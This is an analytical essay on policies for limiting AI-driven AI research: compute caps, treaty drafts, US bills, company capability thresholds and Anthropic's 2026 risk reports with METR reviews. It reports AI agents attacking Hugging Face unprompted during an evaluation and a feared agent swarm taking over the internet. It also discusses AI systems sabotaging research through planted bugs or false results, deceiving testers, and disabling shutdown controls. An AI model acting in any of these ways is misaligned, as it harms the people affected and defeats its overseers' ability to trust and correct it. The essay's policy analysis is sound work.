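If research ability is capped but compute is not, developers can still build larger models, and human researchers can still improve the methods. Models would get better at chemistry or programming through scale alone, and some might cross the research limit without their developers intending it. Violations would also be harder to detect than violations of a compute limit. A developer could keep a strong research model for internal use and never submit it for testing, and from outside, a data centre where AI systems design experiments looks much like one where they answer customers' questions.

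Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing forbidden work. Barnett suggests either looking for prohibited kinds of work on the chips or confirming that the chips run only approved models. Both checks would need inspectors in the data centres. A serious ban on research ability would therefore need many of the verification measures that supporters of compute limits propose, though inspectors would look for different things.

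Under both limits, specialised systems and existing products could keep improving, and so could algorithms, at the pace of human researchers. The historical rate of threefold growth comes largely from years when people did nearly all the research, so even with both limits a compute cap would keep becoming less effective. This is why MIRI wants Article VIII to apply to people as well as machines. Applying it to people also gives inspectors another way to catch offenders. Scher and colleagues would allow monitored training runs to use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in the code submitted for a run would be evidence of banned research. A new algorithm is also of little use to a developer who cannot train anything with it. The remaining risk is a small group with ordinary hardware and an idea that needs few chips, which Scher and colleagues admit would be hard to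 detect.

In MIRI's plan, Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. That assumption now looks doubtful, because METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that existing models already speed up AI research. Governments that adopted the agreement now would therefore have to control what the best existing models do as well as prevent new ones. Research ability would matter even under a treaty based on inputs, because inspectors would need to know which existing models to watch.

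### Objections to limits on inputs

A cap on compute would stop a harmless protein or weather model at 10²⁴ operations, just as it would a dangerous one. To address this, under both drafts the international body could allow larger runs for medicine, self-driving vehicles or safety testing, under supervision. In the website's version, these exemptions require a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council.

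The exemptions reduce the cap's drawbacks but bring back some of the difficulty it was meant to avoid, since an official has to judge what a model will be able to do before anyone trains it. This should be easier for a specialised model, because inspectors can check that its training data contains, for example, only proteins. It is much harder for a general scientific assistant, which needs to read and write code and reason about experiments. A ban on research ability might also stop such an assistant.

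Caps may also do little to prevent efficiency research, much of which needs few chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 improvements to pretraining behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. The experiments behind the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, which is 1/250 of the level at which MIRI's agreement starts to monitor training. A quarter of the improvements took a negligible number of operations, because they were quicker ways of doing the same arithmetic. About half of the 36 would still have been possible if a law had limited every researcher to eight H100s, and the drafts leave clusters twice that size unmonitored.

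Barnett's count probably understates how much compute research needs. It leaves out failed experiments, much of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model, post-training, and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. But he also notes that researchers short of compute would learn to use less of it. MIRI concludes that a cap needs Article VIII as well. It acknowledges that this is unattractive, and Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

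Supporters of a cap can reply that AI systems doing research need chips for experiments just as people do, so limiting compute also slows the recursive loop. In Barnett's catalogue, the operations used for a typical new idea grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. On that trend, the median idea in 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s, so a cap that would have allowed many past ideas could prevent many future ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that some of the best improvements look modest in small tests, so researchers without large clusters might never notice them. The evidence is divided on how much compute limits AI research, so it is unclear how much a cap would slow automated research.

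A limit on the size of each training run would let a company run thousands of small experiments, a task well suited to an AI researcher that doesn't tire. MIRI's definition closes part of this gap by counting a large search over training settings as a single run. Separate small experiments on different ideas would still be allowed under the cap, so only the research restrictions would apply to them.

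## The case for general limits, for slower development without a ban, or for no limit

Limits on research ability, compute and algorithms are all meant to slow the loop in which AI helps build better AI. Some people think the loop is the wrong target, because the danger comes from very capable AI, however developers build it. Others agree that the loop is dangerous but would slow it without banning it, and a third group would not limit it.

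### A limit on general capability

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supports building it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed.

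The prohibition would apply to a system whether people or AI designed it, whereas a ban on research ability would still let people develop such a system themselves.

A general limit also appeals to people who doubt that research ability can be separated from general ability. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, observes that even pessimists expect self-improvement to come from general systems rather than narrow ones such as chess engines. If so, legislators might as well limit general capability explicitly. But a general system could read, write and reason well and still choose bad experiments, even if every good AI researcher is a general system.

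A general limit can also take effect too late. Suppose a law bans models above a certain level of capability, which the best models would have reached in two years at the old pace. If AI progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, they will reach it in one year, or sooner if the gains compound. A developer could also use a legal model just below the limit to discover most of what it needs to build one above it. *A Narrow Path* guards against this by combining a limit on general intelligence with its rule against AI improving AI.

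Amodei proposed a conditional general limit in November 2026. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds and block companies from training or deploying models that exceed them unless safety has improved to match. He prefers this to a cap on compute, but his essay gives no values for the thresholds. The agency would also have to judge whether safety had kept up, and safety is harder to measure than skill at chemistry or programming.

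### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues for slowing down because AI has sped up its own development and because, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as poorly aligned with its developers' intentions, could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

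He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of that time. They can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. But he doesn't want developers to stop. In the November essay he gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks it is possible to build it safely.

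In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz also wants him to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would, he and supporters of a treaty disagree mostly about whether they can get one; otherwise, they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

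In July, well before Amodei's first essay, employees of the leading companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The letter had 1,224 signatories when the blogger Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which points out that they wanted the means to coordinate later, not a slower pace now. The letter therefore contains no trigger for a slowdown. But it does identify "automated AI development" as the thing to be paced, which is closer to research ability than the Statement on Superintelligence comes.

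The signatories looked to governments because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement among AI developers that no company could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, so a slowdown needs penalties for racing. Salib suggests that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each company would rather slow down if the others did and races only because it expects them to race. In that case, trustworthy evidence that the others had slowed might be enough to make each company slow down.

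The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would supply such evidence. Each frontier company would give outsiders, such as METR staff, lasting access similar to that of employees, as some banks do for bank supervisors. The evaluators would check that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. They would not decide when to slow down.

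Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI promised to match it. Mowshowitz says the companies have since let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Those secrets likely concern the methods that speed up research, so access may be most limited for the work evaluators most need to examine. Amodei now wants a law requiring these arrangements, since one company that refuses could endanger everyone.

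### What a waiting period would do

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would begin whenever a company finished training a much more capable model. A qualified agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor and calls full self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

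The growth model from the case for targeting research ability gives a rough estimate of the wait's effect. Suppose that AI does all the research, that r is 1.2, and that each doubling of software efficiency produces a new model. During the wait, the old model continues the research at half the new model's speed, so a wait of W days adds W/2 days to every doubling after the first.

| Wait | 2nd doubling (months) | 6th doubling (months) | All six doublings (months) |
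|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 3.4 | 27.5 |
| 14 days | 5.6 | 3.6 | 28.6 |
| 60 days | 6.3 | 4.4 | 32.4 |
| 90 days | 6.8 | 4.8 | 34.9 |

A 90-day wait makes the six doublings take about 27% longer, but each doubling after the second is still shorter than the one before. Because a fixed wait doesn't stop this acceleration, the agency's power to extend the wait matters more than its starting length. The old model and the human staff might do more during the wait than the calculation assumes, which would weaken its effect. A company could also avoid the wait by training a series of slightly better models, none of which counted as much more capable.

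The wait may be more useful as time for testing. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, which would fit into a 90-day wait but not into a 60-day one or the 14-day one that Anthropic is trying first. The exemption also helps, because the new model could speed up safety research during the wait while the old one was used for everything else.

Companies would have to separate safety research from other research, however, and much work counts as both. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety, with auditors checking that they publish nearly all the code and results from that share. A company would then have little reason to disguise valuable capability research as safety work, because its rivals could read it. The government would adjust the minimum share as measured capability rose, so the slowdown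 would begin automatically.

Anthropic has also tried slowing down by itself. It delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, and Amodei says it will wait longer if he isn't satisfied with the progress by then. According to Freedom Bunker, he called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up about 12% to 23% of such a lead over China.

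### Disclosure and comprehension audits

Disclosure rules are less demanding for companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to publish test results, safety frameworks and regular reports on their overall risk, and to engage at least one independent evaluator. Laws in California and New York already require some of this. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that most such information is still not required, so companies release it voluntarily or not at all. In June, Amodei went further and proposed mandatory testing for the risks of automated research, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

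Disclosure gives governments the facts they would need to decide on a slowdown, though it doesn't slow development by itself. It works only if the reports are honest, and Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a company determined to mislead couldn't easily game.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, a rule that would itself slow development. Auditors independent of the research team pick a piece of its work, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. They study it, then call the people responsible to a meeting much like an oral thesis defence, where the team must explain without AI help how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail. Somebody on the team must understand each important aspect, though no single person has to understand them all.

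If the team fails, the company must pause every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team fixes the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. A team that doesn't hold the meeting in time faces the same restrictions until it does.

Auditors can examine only a sample. If a fraction f of contributions would fail an audit, and failures are independent, the chance that n random audits all miss them is (1 − f)ⁿ. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits can therefore detect a general loss of understanding but often miss a few badly understood projects. Bodkin and colleagues would also use warning signs, such as a lack of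 human review, to choose what to audit.

The audits would limit automation without requiring anyone to measure a model's research ability. Anthropic's models "lead" 26% of its research work, and under its definition of leading, the human supervisor must approve the results but need not understand them. If supervisors could no longer understand the work, the audits would slow the company to a pace people could follow. That pace might rise as AI tools got better at explaining the research, so the audits do not set a fixed limit.

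Staff can understand a project without knowing whether it is safe. Bodkin and colleagues do not expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can do that well. A team could understand exactly how it changed the training recipe, pass the audit, and still not know why the resulting model deceives its testers.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, endorsed Amodei's call but suggested a much weaker form of pacing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thinks research is unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would not stop the recursive loop, which runs on models that companies use internally. Amodei's proposed risk assessments would instead begin when a company starts training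 a new frontier model or using it internally.

### The case for no special limit

President Trump's objection to a slowdown is about winning. He answered Amodei's first essay with "Whoever wins AI wins," according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto. If AI research ability gives its owner a growing lead, as the growth model implies when r is above 1, a country that gives it up takes the greatest risk of falling behind. The prospect of a growing lead therefore makes the ability look both dangerous and worth having.

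This is a strong reason not to act alone, but a weaker reason to oppose an agreement that others also keep. Such an agreement will be hard to reach. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping, China's leader, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Even so, the Trump administration has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei says that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence favours steps similar to embedded evaluators. IFP, a Washington think tank, responded to the employees' letter by recommending that the two countries use their dialogue to prepare ways of verifying limits, even if neither wants limits yet.

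*AI as Normal Technology* argues more generally for restraint in regulation. It treats AI as a tool that people can keep under control, like electricity or the internet, and predicts that large economic effects will take decades because people adopt new methods slowly. If that is right, drastic measures against superintelligence could do harm for little benefit, and governments should focus on making society more resilient. On this view, faster AI research would not change the world equally fast, since hospitals and factories would still take years to change. But slow adoption does not protect against a dangerous model inside the company that built it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, before any customer had adopted them.

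Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, would go further and spread AI research ability as widely as possible. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its Fable 5 model would quietly give less effective help to users developing frontier models. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of its traffic, and backed down after researchers protested. In a response quoted by Willison (2026), Howard wrote that Anthropic had limited everyone else's use of the best model while keeping it for its own frontier research, which would both advance the frontier and concentrate power.

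Howard said that if a company really wanted to slow recursive self-improvement, it should bar itself from using its own top model for frontier research and give everyone else access. By definition, he argued, the frontier would then not advance. But a rival could use the model to catch up and then overtake the company. The new leader would then have to stop using its own top model for frontier research, but the frontier would already have moved. The company's own researchers could also advance the frontier without the model. Howard's plan would do more to spread power than to slow progress. He openly opposes slowing self-improvement and wants to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible".

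Howard's suspicion about motives is harder to dismiss. In a video for investors, shown weeks before Amodei's November essay, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that the company's advantage would grow as it approached recursive self-improvement, because Claude would find ways to save compute on its own. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, similarly complains that Amodei's rules would let the leading companies write the law and shut out competitors. He also objects that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could stop it. Diario TI describes the proposed law as covering only frontier companies, which partly answers the complaint about competitors, though a smaller company would face the rules just as it began to catch up.

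### "No AIs improving AIs"

These writers mostly oppose limits on progress in general. A critic who uses the name starship006 (2024) instead accepted much of *A Narrow Path* but objected to its rule that no AI may improve another AI, which seemed extreme to this critic. The plan's bans on systems that can break out of their environment and on systems whose abilities have no known bounds seemed reasonable to the critic, and its limit on general intelligence possibly so.

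It was meant to prevent an intelligence explosion that nobody could manage, and to stop determined people from using AI to break through the plan's other limits. The critic replied that the likelihood of an explosion was controversial, and that other measures would handle determined people better.

The rule also depended on whether AI played a "major role" in improving AI. Its drafters would have allowed a coding assistant to correct typing errors or write trivial functions. But starship006 also considered a function that searches for good training settings trivial, even though such a function directly improves a model. Programmers often edit a first draft written by an assistant, and it was unclear how much faster this must make them before the assistant's role becomes major. Companies would press for the loosest reading because a strict one would obstruct their basic work. The critic preferred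 a simpler plan based on control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if a model tried to get around them.

Supporters of the rule can answer part of this criticism better now than in 2024. METR's findings at Anthropic do not prove that an intelligence explosion will follow, but they make the worry much less speculative. A law that bound every company would also weaken the competitive pressure to stretch its terms. The criticism that the boundary is vague still stands. If the law limited a model's ability rather than its role in a particular project, officials would not have to judge each function, but they would have to define how much ability is too much. Reason's criticism of the Sanders and Casar bill shows that such a limit is also hard to word.

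### Whether AI systems would choose to improve themselves

Good, like most writers on runaway AI, assumes that a system able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib thinks a capable system would usually have reason not to. He uses words such as "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

A model that pursued some goal and could train a more capable successor would face the same problem that people face with AI, because the successor might pursue a different goal, compete for resources and shut its maker down. Copying the original training objective would not remove the risk. In Salib's example, developers reward a model for making paper clips, but it learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same reward, and the successor finds that casting clips is more efficient and learns to value casting, which makes it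 a dangerous failure from the first model's standpoint.

Whether a model would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising this risk, improving AI, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib thinks they will emerge in that order, from easiest to hardest, because most people can grasp the risk, only a few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. A model that understood the risk but could not yet prevent it would refuse to improve itself. Salib therefore predicts that AI will plateau at roughly human-level ability if the choice is left to the AI systems.

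When people direct the research, the AI systems don't decide whether it happens. A company decides to train the next model, and the current one helps because it was given the task. Salib accepts this limit to his argument. He warns in a footnote that people might improve AI using narrow systems that have no awareness of their own situation, which he calls "a serious danger". He also says that people could waste the plateau by pushing AI past human level themselves, including by running millions of human-level systems together.

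Evidence since 2024 has fitted the human-directed case better than the plateau. Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research work, and progress has sped up. Perhaps today's models are not yet the goal-seeking agents Salib describes. The Hugging Face incident, in which Amodei says agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, is some evidence against Salib's assumption that an agent's goals will usually centre on itself. But it is only one incident, and Amodei runs a rival company.

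If Salib is right about future models, human-directed research would be more dangerous in one respect. A system with reason to prevent better AI might sabotage the project it was working on, and Salib's list of possible methods includes corrupted data, planted bugs and false results. Sabotage would slow the loop, but it would also mean that a company could not trust its main source of research. Comprehension audits might expose some of the sabotage, if the people in charge still understood the work well enough to notice a problem.

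## How bills, treaty drafts and company policies define the prohibited ability

The American bills, *A Narrow Path* and the AI companies' safety policies all address AI that builds better AI, but their rules apply to different things. Some describe an ability, so they cover a model that could do AI research even if nobody has asked it to. Others describe an activity and apply only once somebody uses a model to improve AI. Others describe an outcome, such as a doubling in the pace of progress. Suppose a developer builds a model that could run an AI research programme, but sells it only to chemists and never uses it for its own research. A rule about ability prohibits the model. A rule about activity allows it, and so does a rule about outcomes, because the developer's own progress has not changed.

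### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders's bill is S. 5493 and Representative Casar's companion bill in the House is H.R. 10538. Both were still in committee in November, as Landes reported in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Bills that have not passed expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027 and could change the wording then.

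The bill combines three tests. Its permanent ban on superintelligence limits general capability, and its pause above 10²⁵ operations limits compute. Its limit on AI research ability is part of a separate ban on any system with what the bill calls a superintelligence precursor characteristic.

The sponsors have described the ban on superintelligence in two ways. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies it to AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reported the same definition when Sanders announced the bill on 3 September. According to Orlando Advocate, the sponsors' press release when they introduced the bill on 23 September instead described AI that exceeds human performance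 "across most domains". A model that equalled a good professional in law, medicine and programming might meet the first description but not the second.

The precursor clause depends less on comparisons with people. Reason reports that the bill defines a precursor characteristic as any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. A system with any one of the six would be illegal.

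The ban covers anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it. Including internal use closes a gap, since a developer gets most of the benefit of a research model without selling it. The words "possess" and "fund" extend the ban well beyond developers. A university that had downloaded the weights of an open model with the listed ability would possess a banned system, and an investor in the model's developer might be funding one.

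"Automate" and "greatly accelerate" are both hard to apply. "Greatly accelerate" has no unit, baseline or number. It could refer to how quickly a researcher finishes a task, a laboratory finds better algorithms, or the laboratory's finished models improve, and these speeds can change by very different amounts. "Automate" might mean doing all AI research without people, in which case no current model qualifies, going by METR's findings at Anthropic. But if automating one part of the process is enough, a program that searches for good training settings might qualify, provided it counts as an AI system.

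Reason also objects that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. This seems to me the weaker part of its criticism, because the prohibition depends on the precursor clause, not on that term. The vagueness of "automate", "greatly accelerate" and "could lead to" matters more, since prosecutors would have to prove that a system met those words.

Reason's stronger point is that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, if the sponsors' description of today's models is right. The sponsors may have intended this, since Casar's promise of an immediate halt would be odd if no system yet had the ability. But his phrase "instead of humans" suggests a narrower target, which Common Dreams described as AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input. On that reading, the models that now help people at Anthropic would remain legal.

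The sponsors could resolve the conflict by deleting "or greatly accelerate" and defining "automate" as carrying out research without human direction. That would answer most of Reason's criticism, but a company could then legally double its pace of progress as long as people still approved each step. The sponsors could instead keep the broad wording and say openly that it covers current models, but then Casar probably wouldn't get the Republican votes he hopes for on a skinny bill.

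The penalties make the vagueness more serious. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

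A developer might train a model for general programming after its previous model noticeably sped up the company's AI research. It would know that the new model may well have the prohibited capacity, but it couldn't find out before training. Even if the developer didn't want to break the law, a prosecutor could argue that starting the run was reckless. A cautious developer would therefore stay well short of the limit, since it wouldn't know where a court would place it. People who want a halt may welcome that, but others would see it as a ban on much more than research ability.

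The new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, would enforce the ban on superintelligence and monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle. If it also published a test for "greatly accelerate", developers would know whether the ban covered their systems. Otherwise judges and juries would have to decide what the phrase means during prosecutions that could each end a company.

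### Khanna's bill and a bill to monitor self-improvement

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act restricts what a system does. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI* (Stan, 2026), which relies on CNBC's account of a summary, reports that the act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human direction. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Khanna had not introduced the bill by the end of September, and Casar's skinny bill was still only a proposal in November.

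The summary gives no measure of how much self-improvement is too much, which avoids the problem of defining "greatly". But today's models mostly don't improve themselves. Instead, a company uses one model to help train another, and the first model's weights don't change. If the final bill prohibits only models that improve themselves, a developer could argue that using a model to build its successor is legal. If the bill also prohibits helping to build a successor, it needs to specify how much help counts, since even a chatbot that explains an error message to an engineer has helped a little.

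A licence could settle such cases in advance. Khanna's agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and independent auditors inside each company would report directly to it. A company unsure whether a system was banned could ask the agency before using it. Under the Sanders and Casar bill's permanent prohibitions, the company could find out only by being prosecuted, unless the new department issued guidance. But a licensing agency could approve so much that the ban meant little, or so little that it amounted to a general pause.

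The criminal penalties are also narrower. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. An engineer whose model unexpectedly became good at AI research would face much less risk of prosecution than under a rule that punishes recklessness. But a company might try to avoid the second penalty by claiming that internal research use isn't deployment. The Sanders and Casar bill rules out that argument.

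The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to track AI self-improvement, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Rep. Pat Harrigan, a Republican who is leading the bill with Whitesides, a Democrat, wants NIST to understand these capabilities before they advance beyond its ability to measure them. The bill prohibits nothing, but without such measurements an agency could hardly decide which activities to approve or what "greatly" should mean.

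### "Major role" in *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path* also prohibits an activity, but its test is whether an AI plays a "major role" in improving another AI, which is a matter of degree. The plan allows typing corrections and trivial functions. In 2024, starship006 questioned the line between these uses and a major role, and it has become harder to draw since then because AI now contributes to nearly every part of the work of improving AI.

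How large a role Claude has at Anthropic depends on what an inspector measures. Its role is plainly major if the inspector counts lines of code, but much smaller if the inspector looks at who chooses the research questions, because people still make most of those choices. An inspector could instead estimate how much longer the work would have taken without AI. That measure is the closest to the worry about runaway progress, but the inspector couldn't look up the answer in any record of the project.

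One advantage of the plan's rule over the precursor clause is that a model capable of AI research stays legal for other uses, so the chemist can keep using it. The disadvantage is that inspectors have to watch what companies do with their models as well as test the models. Article VIII of the MIRI treaty drafts would require even more supervision because it also covers human researchers, and it defines no prohibited ability.

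### Company thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary policy with a capability threshold for AI research. Each company decides whether its own models have reached the threshold. If a model has, the policy normally requires stronger safeguards rather than a permanent halt.

Anthropic's threshold used to describe an ability. In 2025 its Responsible Scaling Policy included a level for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely. The version in force since July 2026 describes an outcome. Cotra paraphrases it as two conditions:

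1. Anthropic observes or expects that its overall progress in capabilities is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating AI research, and not to more compute or other inputs.

The word "expects" lets the company act on a forecast without waiting for months of measurements. "Plausibly" sets a low standard of proof, which suits a warning better than a criminal offence. By this point, according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

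Whether a company meets the first condition depends heavily on the earlier period chosen for comparison. Suppose its index score rose by 10 points a year for two years, then by 15 points a year for two more, and now rises by 28 points a year. Progress is now 2.2 times as fast as the four-year average of 12.5 points, but less than 1.9 times as fast as the fastest sustained rate, so by the second measure the company has not reached the threshold. Anthropic's wording requires the second measure, which makes the threshold harder to reach. It also requires a judgement about when AI began to contribute "much", because a faster period after that date can't be used as the baseline.

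OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached the High level if its effect was like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reached the Critical level if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it let OpenAI complete a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

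Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also had two levels. One covered models that had made AI progress substantially faster than it was between 2020 and 2024, for example by doubling its pace. The other covered a model that could fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Both companies revise these documents, so the 2025 wording shows how they approached the problem but may not be what binds them now.

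The thresholds in these policies differ in size and in what they measure. Doubling the pace of overall progress could meet the threshold at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but OpenAI's Critical level required a fivefold speedup unless the model was already a superhuman scientist. OpenAI's High level measured help to individual researchers, which can increase greatly before the pace of overall progress doubles.

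Cotra's rough calculation shows how large the difference may be. AI capabilities depend on training compute as well as software, so if only software progress speeds up, its pace has to more than double to double the pace of overall progress. She uses a factor of two to three. She then assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally to software progress. Labour then has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so doubling the pace of software progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. An assistant that doubled every researcher's useful work would speed up software progress by a factor of √2, or about 41%, and overall progress by less. A company could therefore reach a threshold for individual researchers' productivity long before one for overall progress.

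A legislator would have to choose between measuring output per researcher and measuring overall progress before putting a number in a statute. Doubling output per researcher is a modest effect, but if Cotra's assumptions are right, overall progress doubles only when researchers work at several times their old speed.

### How Anthropic applied its threshold in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports are a test of how well an outcome threshold works when the company itself applies it. The February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. These models scored so highly on most of the tests of independent work that the results could no longer show whether they had reached the threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members instead.

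A survey of 16 employees is weak evidence about whether a company has crossed a threshold, even if every answer is honest. If one employee in ten believed the company had crossed it, a random sample of 16 would include none of them nearly a fifth of the time. Employees also have to estimate how fast they would work without the tools they use every day. METR (2026) published the original and updated versions of its review together in May because it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

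Anthropic published its second report in August, covering February to July. A security writer's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" but was less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

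METR reviewed the claim with access to a private version of the report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Part of the uncertainty may come from the phrase "twice as fast". Benzinga's account compares the current pace with the pace Anthropic would have had without AI. The policy, as Cotra describes it, compares the current pace with an earlier one and then asks whether AI plausibly caused the increase. The two comparisons can give opposite answers. If progress had doubled by October and AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Progress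 would then be 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 times, as fast as it would have been without AI. That is less than a doubling, but the same evidence could satisfy both conditions in the policy.

This doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong about July, because the calculation uses October's figures and METR's range for the overall acceleration was wide. The published estimates also rose over the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz recalls that the documentation released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. He cites about 1.7 from the documentation for a Haiku model and about 1.9 from METR in November, once the evaluators had included unreleased models. An estimate based only on public models would have been lower, so the result depends on which models outsiders can see.

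After METR's findings appeared, McCandlish wrote that many of them matched his own and that Anthropic would publish its analysis within weeks. According to ETV Bharat, the analysis will cover where the company stands against its policy and what new safety and security steps it is taking. McCandlish did not directly say in his statement whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July or since.

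METR thought the company might have crossed its threshold while the risk remained low, as one would expect of an early warning. A criminal law that used the same threshold would prohibit models that outside evaluators considered low-risk. Legislators might still want that, because the threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger arrives, but they would have to defend the ban on those grounds. Casar's description of the threat as already here would not fit such a case.

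Anthropic also controls the evidence, and its redactions make METR's judgement hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A regulator enforcing a threshold would need a similar power from the start, and might also need permission to see data that companies regard as their most valuable secrets.

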